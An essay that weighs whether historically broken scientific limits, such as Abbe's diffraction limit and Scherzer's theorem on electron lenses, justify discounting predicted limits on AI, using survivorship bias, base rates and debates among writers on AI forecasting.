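# Do broken scientific limits show that predicted limits on AI will be broken too?

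## What a claimed limit is, and how survivorship bias distorts the record

A claimed limit is a published or expert statement that nothing can exceed a certain level of performance, or that nobody can do a certain thing. Physicists have made such statements about microscopes, engineers about flying machines and computer chips, and demographers about human lifespan. Some people say that artificial intelligence will never manage a particular task, and others that its progress will stall when training data, electricity or computing power runs short. An AI ceiling is a claimed limit on what AI systems can do, or on how far or how fast they can improve.

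People who doubt predicted limits on AI often argue that experts have called things impossible that someone later did, so the limits experts predict today deserve little weight. Some critics accept every example but object that the sample is biased, because limits that held make dull stories that few people repeat. Others set the examples aside and ask whether each claimed limit rests on a theorem, a tested law of physics, an engineering assumption, a trend, or only a failure to think of a method.

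A single broken limit shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. To decide how far to discount the next claim, we need to know how often such claims have failed, which requires knowing how many were made and how each turned out. Two well-known cases from microscopy show that it can be hard to say even how a claim turned out.

### Abbe's limit on light microscopes

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light waves spread as they pass through a lens, an effect called diffraction, so the image of a single point is a small blurred spot, and two points that lie too close together merge into one. The smallest distance at which they still separate is

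d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. Light of 500 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4 give d = 500 / 2.8, or about 180 nm. Many viruses are smaller than that.

One way to see finer detail is to change the numbers in the formula. X-rays have a much shorter wavelength than visible light, and X-ray microscopes reached a resolution of about 30 nm, though they do not suit living cells. Two lenses facing each other widen the aperture, which improved resolution along the microscope's axis from about 500 nm to about 100 nm. Diffraction still limits the resolution of both kinds of microscope.

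Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed something different in *Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission* (1994). Their starting point was the fluorescence microscope, in which a focused laser makes dye molecules in the specimen glow and the instrument builds up an image by moving the laser spot across it. The spot cannot be smaller than diffraction allows. Hell and Wichmann's idea was to send in a second beam that forces the excited molecules at the edge of the spot to give up their energy before they can fluoresce. Only the molecules near the centre go on glowing, and the microscope records light from an area much smaller than the one it lit. In the usual form of the result, the resolution becomes

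d ≈ λ / (2 NA √(1 + I / Iₛ))

where I is the intensity of the second beam and Iₛ is a constant of the dye. If I is 24 times Iₛ, the square root is 5 and the 180 nm of the earlier example shrink to about 36 nm. Hell and Wichmann themselves calculated 35 nm.

The first measurements passed Abbe's limit by a fairly small margin. In 1999 Klar and Hell's *Subdiffraction resolution in far-field fluorescence microscopy* reported an improvement in resolution from 150 to 106 ± 8 nm, using a lens of NA 1.4 and light of 388 nm. Abbe's formula gives 139 nm for those figures. A demonstration in 2000 shrank the spot by up to a factor of six along the axis, two across it and 18 in volume, according to Laser Focus World's *Confocal microscopy stimulated emission breaks resolution barriers*. A stronger second beam would sharpen the spot further, until the strain on the dye and specimen became the new obstacle.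 By 2004 the method had reached 50 nm, according to *New law in light microscopy allows for unprecedented resolution* (Hell, 2004).

Abbe was still right about focused light. The laser in Klar and Hell's instrument excited a patch of molecules as wide as diffraction requires. But the instrument could switch off some of the molecules in that patch so that they didn't all glow together, which Abbe's formula doesn't account for.

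### Scherzer's theorem on electron lenses

An electron microscope uses a beam of electrons instead of light. Electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light, and within a few years of the first instrument in 1931, electron microscopes could show finer detail than any light microscope of the time. Their weakness was their lenses, which are magnetic or electric fields that bend the beam. Electrons that pass through the outer part of such a lens focus closer to it than electrons that pass near the middle, so a point is blurred into a disc. This fault is called spherical aberration. The lenses also have chromatic aberration, which means that electrons of different energies focus at different distances.

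Makers of glass lenses cancel these faults by combining a lens with another whose error has the opposite sign. In 1936 the German physicist Otto Scherzer proved that this is impossible with round electron lenses. An integral gives the size of each aberration, and Rose explains in *Correction of Aberrations* that Scherzer showed the quantity under the integral can be written as a sum of positive squared terms. The aberration therefore can't be negative, whatever the lens's design.

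*Scherzer's theorem*, a page by CEOS, a firm that makes correcting devices, lists three conditions for the proof: the fields are rotationally symmetric, they do not change with time, and the space they fill contains no electric charge. Hawkes (2014), in *Future directions in high-resolution electron microscopy*, mentions another, which excludes electron mirrors. Microscopes that met these conditions had poor resolution for their wavelength. According to Rose (2013), in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*, standard electron microscopes resolved details about a hundred wavelengths across, while modern light microscopes resolve details slightly smaller than one wavelength.

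Scherzer himself showed in 1947 that correction becomes possible in theory if any one of the conditions is dropped, and he proposed a corrector built from lens elements that are not round. A year later Dennis Gabor invented holography as another way to get round the same fault. Four decades of disappointing attempts followed. Seeliger built Scherzer's corrector and tested it for about five years, but the instrument was too unstable to benefit. In 1956 Möllenstedt widened the beam until spherical aberration outweighed every other defect, and the image sharpened about sevenfold when he switched the corrector on. This proved the principle, but the result was no better than an ordinary microscope's. Richard Feynman challenged the audience of his 1959 lecture on very small things to improve the lenses, as NTNU's *The Kavli Prize to pioneers in Electron Microscopy!* (2020) recounts. Deltrap cancelled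 the aberration in 1964 but gained nothing, because other defects set the resolution of his instrument. Crewe and Beck spent six years in Chicago, from 1972, without finding a workable setting. Nobody could measure and remove the remaining errors before the apparatus drifted. Rose writes that funding agencies around the world eventually refused to pay for more.

The Volkswagen Foundation took the risk of funding the corrector in 1991. In July 1997 Maximilian Haider, Knut Urban, Rose and their colleagues used a 200-kilovolt microscope to obtain atomic-resolution images of gallium arsenide. Their corrector had improved the microscope's resolution from 0.24 nm to about 0.12 nm. Electrons at that voltage have a wavelength of roughly 0.0025 nm, so the resolution improved from about 96 wavelengths to 48. Ondrej Krivanek had similar success with a scanning instrument in 1998.

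Scherzer's 1936 theorem still holds. A corrected microscope still contains a round lens with positive spherical aberration, and the corrector offsets it with negative aberration from elements that are not round. Correcting the aberration also exposed new obstacles. One advanced instrument performed worse than its predecessor after engineers added a chromatic corrector, and Hawkes reports that they traced the loss to magnetic noise from weak thermal currents in the metal of the column.

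### Refuted, bypassed, held or unresolved

A claimed limit falls into one of four categories. It is refuted if it was false. Aeroplanes, for example, refuted the claim that no machine heavier than air can fly. It is bypassed if it stays true under its assumptions but a method outside them achieves what it seemed to forbid, as happened with Abbe's and Scherzer's limits. It has held if serious attempts to break it have failed, as they have with the rule that no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. It is unresolved if it is too recent or too few people have tested it.

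For the argument about AI, a limit counts as broken if its practical prediction failed, whether the limit was refuted or bypassed. Someone planning around an AI ceiling wants to know whether AI will exceed it, and gains little from learning afterwards that the ceiling was correct for the method its author had in mind. Other rules are defensible, and each would classify the two microscopy cases differently.

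| Rule for calling a limit broken | Abbe (1873) | Scherzer (1936) |
|---|---|---|
| The statement proves false | Not broken | Not broken |
| Somebody publishes a method that could get past it | 1994 | 1947 |
| A laboratory shows that the method has the intended effect | 1999 | 1956 |
| An instrument resolves finer detail than the limit seemed to allow | 1999 (2000 along the axis as well) | 1997 |

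In 1990, a historian would have counted one of the two limits as broken if a published method was enough, and neither if a working instrument was required. By 2000, working instruments had broken both, though neither limit had been shown to be false. The date of the count matters because a limit that has held so far may still be broken later. In 1985, Scherzer's limit looked as solid as any, after almost forty years of competent attempts to overcome it.

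The wording of the claim matters too. If Abbe's limit is read as applying to every kind of microscope, electron microscopes broke it in the 1930s. Scherzer's theorem covers two aberrations, and the 1997 corrector removed only the spherical one, so someone counting strictly might record two claims where most people see one. People also tend to drop a claim's conditions when they retell it. "Round, static, charge-free lenses always have spherical aberration" becomes "experts said electron microscopes could never see atoms", which makes it seem that the limit was refuted when it was actually bypassed.

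### Survivorship bias

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, the cases people remember might be a poor sample of the cases that occurred. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter while overlooking the rest.

The best-known early illustration of survivorship bias is in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, from the first century BC. A friend showed Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet with a reputation for atheism, the pictures in a temple dedicated by survivors of storms at sea. The friend asked whether they proved that the gods look after human beings. Diagoras replied that there were no pictures of the people who had drowned.

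Bacon retold the story in *The New Organon* (1620) without naming Diagoras. Cicero's version is about missing evidence, since the drowned could not commission paintings, but Bacon was more interested in evidence that people have and neglect. He wrote that believers in astrology and omens note the predictions that come true and ignore those that fail, even when failures are much more common. He thought the same habit did subtler damage in philosophy and the sciences. His remedy was to give failures more attention than they naturally get, because in establishing a general rule "the negative instance is the more forcible of the two."

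Lists of broken limits may suffer from both faults. Some claims that held left little trace because nobody wrote up the attempts to break them. Others are in textbooks, but readers think of them as physics and don't count them as predictions that came true. Limits that broke also get more publicity. The *2020 Kavli Prize in Nanoscience* (2020) honoured Rose, Haider, Urban and Krivanek for correcting electron lenses, and such occasions prompt people to retell the old claim that it was impossible. Even the failures of Seeliger and Deltrap are easy to find today largely because accounts of the later success begin with them. A claimed limit's retelling rate is the probability that people still recount it, given its outcome. The record is biased when this rate differs between limits that broke and limits that held.

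The modern textbook example of survivorship bias is the mathematician Abraham Wald's work during the Second World War. Wald belonged to Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which answered technical questions for the American armed forces, such as whether a fighter should carry four large guns or eight smaller ones (Conversable Economist, *Lessons from World War II Statisticians*, 2020). In the popular story, officers want to armour bombers where the returning planes have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there did not come back.

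In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared this story with the documents. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical and contain no advice on armour. The story, which is the most popular illustration of survivorship bias, has therefore been embellished in retelling, but its core is sound. W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on the group, later confirmed in print that the military leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts and that Wald saw why this was a mistake.

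Wald's actual method is more instructive than the anecdote. In one example 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Anyone who looked only at the returning planes would count 102 hits, every one of them survived, and might conclude that hits are harmless. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes. Suppose also, as a first approximation, that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. Then only a fraction q² of the planes that take two hits get home, so each returning plane with two holes stands for 1/q² planes, counting those that fell before the second hit could land. The same reasoning applies to every other number of hits. Added together, these groups must make up the 20 per cent of planes that did not come back untouched:

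0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85. About 15 hits in 100 were fatal, though not one fatal hit was available for inspection.

### Base rates and reference classes

Wald could reconstruct the missing cases because he knew that 400 planes had taken off. A list of famous broken limits doesn't include the total number of limits that experts have claimed, so adding examples to it can't show whether the broken ones make up most of that total or a small fraction.

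Ideally we would know the base rate, which is the share of all cases of some kind that turn out a certain way. Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* explains the idea with roulette, where a bet on a single number wins one game in 38, or 2.6 per cent, and stories about winners don't change that. For claimed limits, the base rate is the share of all claims of a given kind, including the ones nobody talks about, that were broken.

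A base rate comes from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and someone has to choose that class because a new claim always belongs to several. For example, the claim that AI progress will slow because developers run out of text to train on is an expert statement of impossibility, a forecast that a resource will run short, and a prediction about computing. There is no reason to expect the same share of broken limits in all three classes. Abbe's and Scherzer's limits fit only the broadest of them especially well, since each was a piece of mathematics about a specific instrument. Cases in a narrow class resemble the new claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, while a broad class mixes theorems with guesses. The most useful classes are those in which researchers can find the claims that held as well as the claims that broke. These tend to be fields where experts published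 their limits as numbers with dates, such as the maximum average lifespan or the smallest workable transistor.

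## The case for discounting claimed limits

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke set out what became known as Clarke's first law. It says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but that when he "states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, Clarke added that in physics, mathematics and astronautics "elderly" means over thirty.

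Clarke blamed such mistakes on failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, an expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics had already been published (chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). In a failure of imagination, an expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important undiscovered one.

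Clarke's "very probably wrong" is a claim about how often distinguished elderly scientists are wrong when they call something impossible, but he supported it with examples instead of a count. Taken literally, his law also implies that perpetual-motion machines are very probably possible, since distinguished elderly physicists say they are impossible. Later writers have used similar examples to argue for more modest conclusions.

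### What the failed forecasts are meant to show

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with advanced AI, accused scientists of inconsistency in *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012). Scientists he talked to would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say that a particular technology was more than fifty years away. If they knew so little about the future, they could not know that either. Muehlhauser suspected that they had looked closely at a problem and mistaken their failure to see a solution for evidence that the problem was extremely hard. He also thought that "AI will not come soon" is as much a prediction as "AI will come soon", even though it sounds like ordinary scientific caution.

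Muehlhauser advised widening the range of possible dates in both directions, because people tend to make such ranges too narrow. In research he quotes, people gave ranges they were 80 per cent sure of, but those ranges contained the right answer only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The figure rose to nearly 60 per cent when people estimated the low end and the high end separately, which made them think of reasons for each.

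Muehlhauser had originally also accused the scientists of overconfidence. He withdrew the accusation after a reader asked how he could know this without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. His remaining argument also applies to optimists, because someone who can't say when a technology will arrive has no good reason to be confident that it will arrive soon.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, discussed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. He thought that researchers who put AGI decades away were really reporting that they didn't see how to build it. People can fail to see how to build something fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 by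 his own later account. Yudkowsky did not conclude that such a forecast means the breakthrough is near, since people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

He added that experts tend to judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have. He asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

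At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no worked-out model behind its longer forecasts. That may be unfair, because answering his question requires knowing the limit of what could be done in that time, and it is much easier to name something far beyond that limit.

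A survey he cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), is better evidence that such forecasts are unstable. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave it a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. Others, who were asked about every occupation, gave it a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have made their final estimate later. Even so, a forecast that can move by 77 years because of the wording and order of questions can't support a firm limit.

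Another reader described how a reasonable forecast could look absurd in hindsight. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect, before each roll, to need twenty more, even when the next roll will be a 1. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the average wait is always fifty years, but there is about a 4 per cent chance that it comes within two years. A forecaster who said "fifty years" just before the breakthrough would have made no mistake. Yudkowsky would still be right that such forecasts give no warning.

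The philosopher Toby Ord uses some of the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Ord writes that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". He therefore accepts that an expert's denial is evidence, and his argument is about what to do when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100. It is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. If an expert's denial lowers our estimate of that chance from 50 to 10 per cent, we have learned a great deal, but we should still take the precaution.

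Ord's argument requires only a minimum for how often new technologies surprise experts. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested one in the comments on Aird's essay. If history contains about a hundred important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies were surprises. That minimum holds even if someone picked those two cases because they were dramatic. But the figure leaves out technologies that experts dismissed and nobody ever built, so it can't show how often such dismissals are wrong.

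### Why one working method is enough

The essayist Gwern suggests in *Technology Forecasting* why experts might be worse at saying what is impossible than at saying what is possible. An inventor needs to find only one method that works, while a critic who says that nothing will work has to rule out every method, including those not yet invented.

Flight is one of Gwern's examples. A critic could have said, correctly, that the Wright brothers' methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people can still fly with balloons, propellers, jets, rockets and helicopters, none of which work like a bird's wing. According to a list of failed predictions published by Quartz, prominent sceptics were right that steam engines were too heavy for aeroplanes but had not allowed for the light petrol engine.

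Suppose there are ten ways to reach some goal, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, and that success or failure in one tells us nothing about the others. All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An expert who examines any one of these methods will be right to say that it will probably fail. But if she concludes that the goal is out of reach, she is probably wrong. Disproving three of the methods would still leave a 52 per cent chance of success, and disproving nine would leave a 10 per cent chance.

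A similar mistake is to judge a single plan without counting its backups. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If engineers have a second, independent way to do each step, also with an 80 per cent chance, each step works 96 per cent of the time and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing all the steps that must go right and none of the alternatives.

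Large projects sometimes try several methods at once. Gwern notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, developed several ways of producing bomb material in parallel, because each faced serious obstacles and only one had to succeed.

### Methods that nobody has thought of

The calculation assumes that somebody can list the ten methods, but the list may be incomplete. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated the alternatives they considered, which is safe only if the right theory was among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best explanation they could think of when a theory nobody had yet conceived, which later scientists came to accept, would have fitted their evidence just as well. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

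One of his main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Darwin did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, though this idea was compatible with what he knew.

Stanford was asking whether we should believe scientific theories, but people often use the same kind of elimination to conclude that something is impossible. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, because all we can do is look at them. He overlooked that their light could reveal what they are made of. That same year, the physicist Charles Wheatstone reported that he could easily tell metals apart by the bright lines in the light of their sparks.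 Astronomers later identified elements in the stars from lines in their light.

Believing in a limit can also discourage people from looking for a way to break it. In 1909 Edward Pickering, the director of the Harvard College Observatory, announced that telescopes had reached their best size and that building bigger ones was pointless. Johnston's *Cosmic blunders that have held back science* reports that the astronomer Avi Loeb put this first on a list of mistakes that delayed discoveries in his field. The 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson in California, larger than any before it, came into use in 1917.

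Some claimed limits don't depend on a list of methods. The law of conservation of energy rules out even perpetual-motion machines that nobody has designed yet, so to doubt the limit we would need a reason to doubt the law, not just a new design. Scherzer's theorem likewise covers every electron lens that meets its conditions, but no others. Stanford's problem is therefore most serious when an expert claims a limit after finding that every known method fails. Gwern similarly concedes that critics of a goal don't need to examine each method if thermodynamics or information theory rules out the goal itself.

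### When all the methods depend on the same thing

The weakest part of the many-methods argument is its assumption that the methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose all ten methods depend on the same condition, such as a strong enough material or a cheap enough source of energy, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it holds. Then the chance that at least one works can't exceed 30 per cent, however many such methods people invent.

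This is easy to miss, because each method can look exactly as promising as before. To keep its overall chance at 10 per cent, each method must have a one-in-three chance of working if the condition holds. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

0.30 × (1 − (2/3)¹⁰) ≈ 0.29

Independence gave 65 per cent. Ninety more methods of the same kind would raise the total by less than one percentage point.

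The electron-lens correctors differed in design, but they all depended on removing the remaining errors before the apparatus drifted. Someone who had treated each corrector as an independent chance of success would have expected success much earlier than it came.

Gwern accepts that some technologies have such a bottleneck and compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would repeatedly turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, make embryos, select among them, and turn the selected embryos back into stem cells. There is probably only one effective way to control those conversions, so if it fails, the plan fails. In genome synthesis, scientists would build the DNA from scratch, using any of several chemical methods to join its parts. Gwern would bet on synthesis, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

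Inventors overlook obstacles just as critics overlook methods. Quartz's list of failed predictions includes optimistic ones as well as pessimistic ones. Popular magazines in the 1950s and 1960s predicted personal jetpacks by 1980 or 2000, but practical models could fly for only 20 to 30 seconds. People have been predicting for roughly eighty years that flying cars are about ten years away. Forecasters who allow for methods nobody has thought of should also allow for unforeseen obstacles, and the two allowances may largely cancel out.

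Even after these objections, it is a mistake to go from "the methods we know will fail" to "nobody will ever do this", unless something rules out the methods we don't know. An expert can have good reasons to think the known methods will fail but very weak reasons to think nobody will ever succeed. But this shows only that the limit is unproven. How likely the limit is to be broken depends on how many separate methods remain and whether they all need the same thing.

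### The search for pessimism that was reasonable but wrong

In 2013 Yudkowsky came across a possible case of such a shared condition. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he had criticised the physicist Enrico Fermi for giving a nuclear chain reaction in uranium only a 10 per cent chance, because he saw nothing in the physics of the time that made it so unlikely. Someone then persuaded him that every way to build a nuclear weapon, even the method that used plutonium, might have depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. If so, nuclear weapons came close to being impossible, and a low estimate might have been justified.

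This led Yudkowsky, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), to ask readers for other cases in which scientists had wrongly called something impossible but had good reasons at the time. He wanted cases in which a careful argument for the other side, using only what people knew then, would have been weaker. Apart from Fermi's estimate, he could think of only one, Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Sun was around sixty million years old. That figure was far too low because nobody yet knew about the nuclear reactions that power the Sun. The example did not quite fit, because Kelvin was estimating an age rather than judging what people could build.

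Readers suggested more cases, which also fitted imperfectly. Geologists had rejected continental drift when nobody could explain how continents moved, and early astronomers had concluded that the Earth stood still because they could not see the shift in the stars that its motion would cause. Both were mistakes about nature and involved no technology. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, came closer. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that such a crystal would be unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it in 2004. Another reader replied that a free sheet tends to roll up, as the theory suggested, and that researchers prevent this by stretching it out or laying it on a backing. In that account, researchers bypassed the limit, and physicists should have thought of using a backing.

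If reasonable but mistaken pessimism is rare, then most experts who wrongly called something impossible could have known better at the time. That would be a reason to distrust careless denials and take careful ones more seriously, which is very different from Clarke's law. But Yudkowsky's search can't show how rare such pessimism is, because he relied on memory, and people may forget sensible experts who were wrong more readily than foolish ones.

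The electron microscope's lens corrector is a good candidate for Yudkowsky's search. The funding agencies that stopped paying for correctors could point to decades of failed attempts by capable people, but they were wrong. Yudkowsky proposed to exclude only technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive, and the first corrector that improved on an ordinary microscope came 61 years after Scherzer's theorem. The same rule would exclude Abbe's limit on light microscopes, which stood for well over a century before a working instrument passed it.

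## The objection that the list of broken limits is a selected sample

Yudkowsky asked his readers for cases in which experts had wrongly called something impossible, so every valid answer was an expert's mistake. If he had asked for correct claims of impossibility, he might have received a longer list. People who argue for discounting claimed limits usually collect their evidence the same way. Their critics reply that such evidence can't show how often experts are wrong.

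### What one failed prediction proves

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained about an argument he kept meeting, most recently in the form that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be harmless, and so AI would be harmless too. He could not see how one false alarm was evidence about the next. He then saw the same form of argument in a story he had liked, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells about Ernest Rutherford. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to release it. Alexander had taken the story as a warning against being too sure that machines will never surpass people.

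Alexander looked for a reading that would rescue both. The story might show that experts can be mistaken, but that refutes only the few people who claim to be completely certain. Someone who doubts that she will win the lottery needn't change her mind when she hears about a person who did. Alternatively, the story might remind listeners of many similar failures they already know about. But they also know of claims that were correct, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Alexander concluded that the reminder is good evidence only if somebody first shows that failed claims of impossibility are more common than accurate ones. He doubted that anybody had done this or could, and he admitted that requiring it would rule out most public argument.

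His condition is right for Clarke's law, under which the expert is probably wrong. It is too strict for Ord, who wants only to justify precautions and could do so even if experts were wrong one time in ten. But Ord still needs to estimate how often experts are wrong, and he can't do that from a handful of stories.

Aird had made much the same point in 2020, though he agreed with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded. He noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all used the same few cases, and guessed that they had either looked for failures or remembered the ones that suited them. He thought anyone who searches for four striking mistakes will probably find them, whether experts are right 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

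Suppose experts have called 1,000 things impossible. If they were right about 99 per cent of them, they made 10 mistakes, and a writer who needs four examples can find them. If they were right about 1 per cent, they made 990 mistakes, and the writer still reports four. Four mistakes would be strong evidence that the experts were unreliable if the writer had picked the four claims at random. All four would be mistakes about 96 per cent of the time if the experts were right about 1 per cent of their claims, but only about once in 200 million attempts if they were right about 99 per cent.

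One of Aird's readers objected that small samples can be very informative. For example, someone who has no idea what a gram is can learn a lot about the weight of sweets by weighing just one. Aird accepted this, but the sweet in that example is picked from the packet at random. He objected less to the number of cases than to how people had found them.

People who play down the risks of AI rely on selected lists too. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared fear of AI with the ancient fear of fire. In a public debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun mentioned Socrates's objections to writing, the Catholic Church's to the printing press, and a belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. All these technologies are still in use, partly because the warnings proved exaggerated. The list leaves out passenger airships, and the pesticides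 and food additives that turned out to be as harmful as people feared. A list of exaggerated warnings can't establish that most warnings about new technology are exaggerated, though they may be. A warning can also be accurate and still look like a false alarm later, which happens less often with claimed limits. Early engines did catch fire, for example, and engineers made them safer partly because people worried about fire.

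Another version of the argument relies on the history of AI itself. Researchers who work on neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, heard for decades that their systems would never do certain things, then built systems that did them. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this experience has misled these researchers. When outsiders say that no program can predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, the researchers expect to prove them wrong too.

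Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the sceptics were wrong, but they think the obstacles have changed. A 1986 paper already contained nearly all the technical ideas that neural networks needed, and the missing data and computing power later became available. Predicting how a person's life will go is difficult for other reasons. In the studies they have in mind, elaborate methods hardly beat simple statistical formulas, and more computing power doesn't make one person's future easier to predict. Other obstacles come from how people use a system. In a project on car loans, for example, data scientists struggled even to define what their program should predict. In medicine or driving, one failure can be catastrophic, so most of the work remains even after a system scores well in the laboratory.

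This objection is about the reference class, because even a complete record of what sceptics said about recognising images would be a poor guide to whether AI can predict crime. But it is hard to tell in advance which class a problem belongs to. Narayanan and Kapoor treated language as a narrow field with clear right answers, and a reader who worked on language replied that it only looks narrow to people who don't know it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited self-driving cars as a promise still unfulfilled, and driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers in several cities.

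### The arithmetic of retelling

How far a selected list can mislead depends on three numbers. Let p be the base rate, the share of all claimed limits that were broken. Let r_b be the retelling rate of broken limits and r_h the retelling rate of limits that held. Then the share of broken limits among those that people remember is

q = p·r_b / (p·r_b + (1 − p)·r_h)

In a hypothetical set of 100 claimed limits, 20 were broken and 80 held. If people still recount half of the broken limits but only 5 per cent of those that held, they recount 10 broken limits and 4 that held. Broken limits then make up 71 per cent of the recounted cases, although only 20 per cent of the claimed limits were broken.

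We see q and want to know p, so the formula has to be turned round:

p = q·r_h / (q·r_h + (1 − q)·r_b)

Only the ratio of the two retelling rates matters. If people retold both kinds of limit half as often, the list would be shorter but its proportions would stay the same. The table shows what the 71 per cent would mean for different ratios.

| How often people retell a broken limit, compared with one that held | Share of all claimed limits that were broken |
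|---|---|
| Half as often | 83% |
| Equally often | 71% |
| Twice as often | 56% |
| 5 times as often | 33% |
| 10 times as often | 20% |
| 50 times as often | 5% |

The same remembered list is therefore compatible with experts being nearly always wrong about limits or nearly always right. Finding 140 remembered cases instead of 14, in the same proportions, would not change the table. In a collection devoted to failed predictions, r_h is zero by design, so q is 100 per cent as long as experts have been wrong at all.

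Measuring the retelling rates would settle the question, but it requires knowing how many limits held and how many were broken. Anyone who knew that could calculate the base rate directly, without the formula. The formula is mainly useful for showing how much a person assumes in going from "most of the cases I know were broken" to "most claimed limits are broken". That inference works only if people are about as likely to retell a limit that held as one that was broken.

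### What the famous sceptics said

The formula treats every remembered case as a real claimed limit. Many of the best-known cases concern aeroplanes and atomic energy, and some of these look quite different when checked against what the speaker said.

Yudkowsky referred to a list of famous people who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. The list gave no sources, so Aird looked up the first and last quotations. He found support for the first, but he found the last only on other pages that also gave no source. He would not have been surprised if many of the rest were apocryphal, even if plenty of people did say such things.

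The most popular quotation of this kind is "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", which collections attribute to Lord Kelvin in 1895, usually without naming a document. In a surviving letter from December 1896, he declined an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In 1902 he told an American newspaper that aeroplanes would never be a practical success. The famous sentence may well be somebody's summary of his opinion, but it is a fair one. It doesn't show how little he offered in support, though, as the letter contains no calculation that anyone could check.

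Newcomb did argue for his claim and stated its conditions. In an essay from the early 1900s, he said that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He left room for future discoveries, which people who quote him tend to forget. But by the definitions used for Abbe and Scherzer, practical flight still refuted his limit. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane from wood, cloth and wire and drove it with a petrol engine, all of which were known when he wrote, and within a few years such machines were crossing the English Channel.

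Wilbur Wright's case is weaker. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Aird points out that this was one private remark, which Wright reported seven years later, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. Wright may have meant it, or he may have been discouraged after a bad season with his gliders. Either way, he was predicting when people would fly, and he kept trying.

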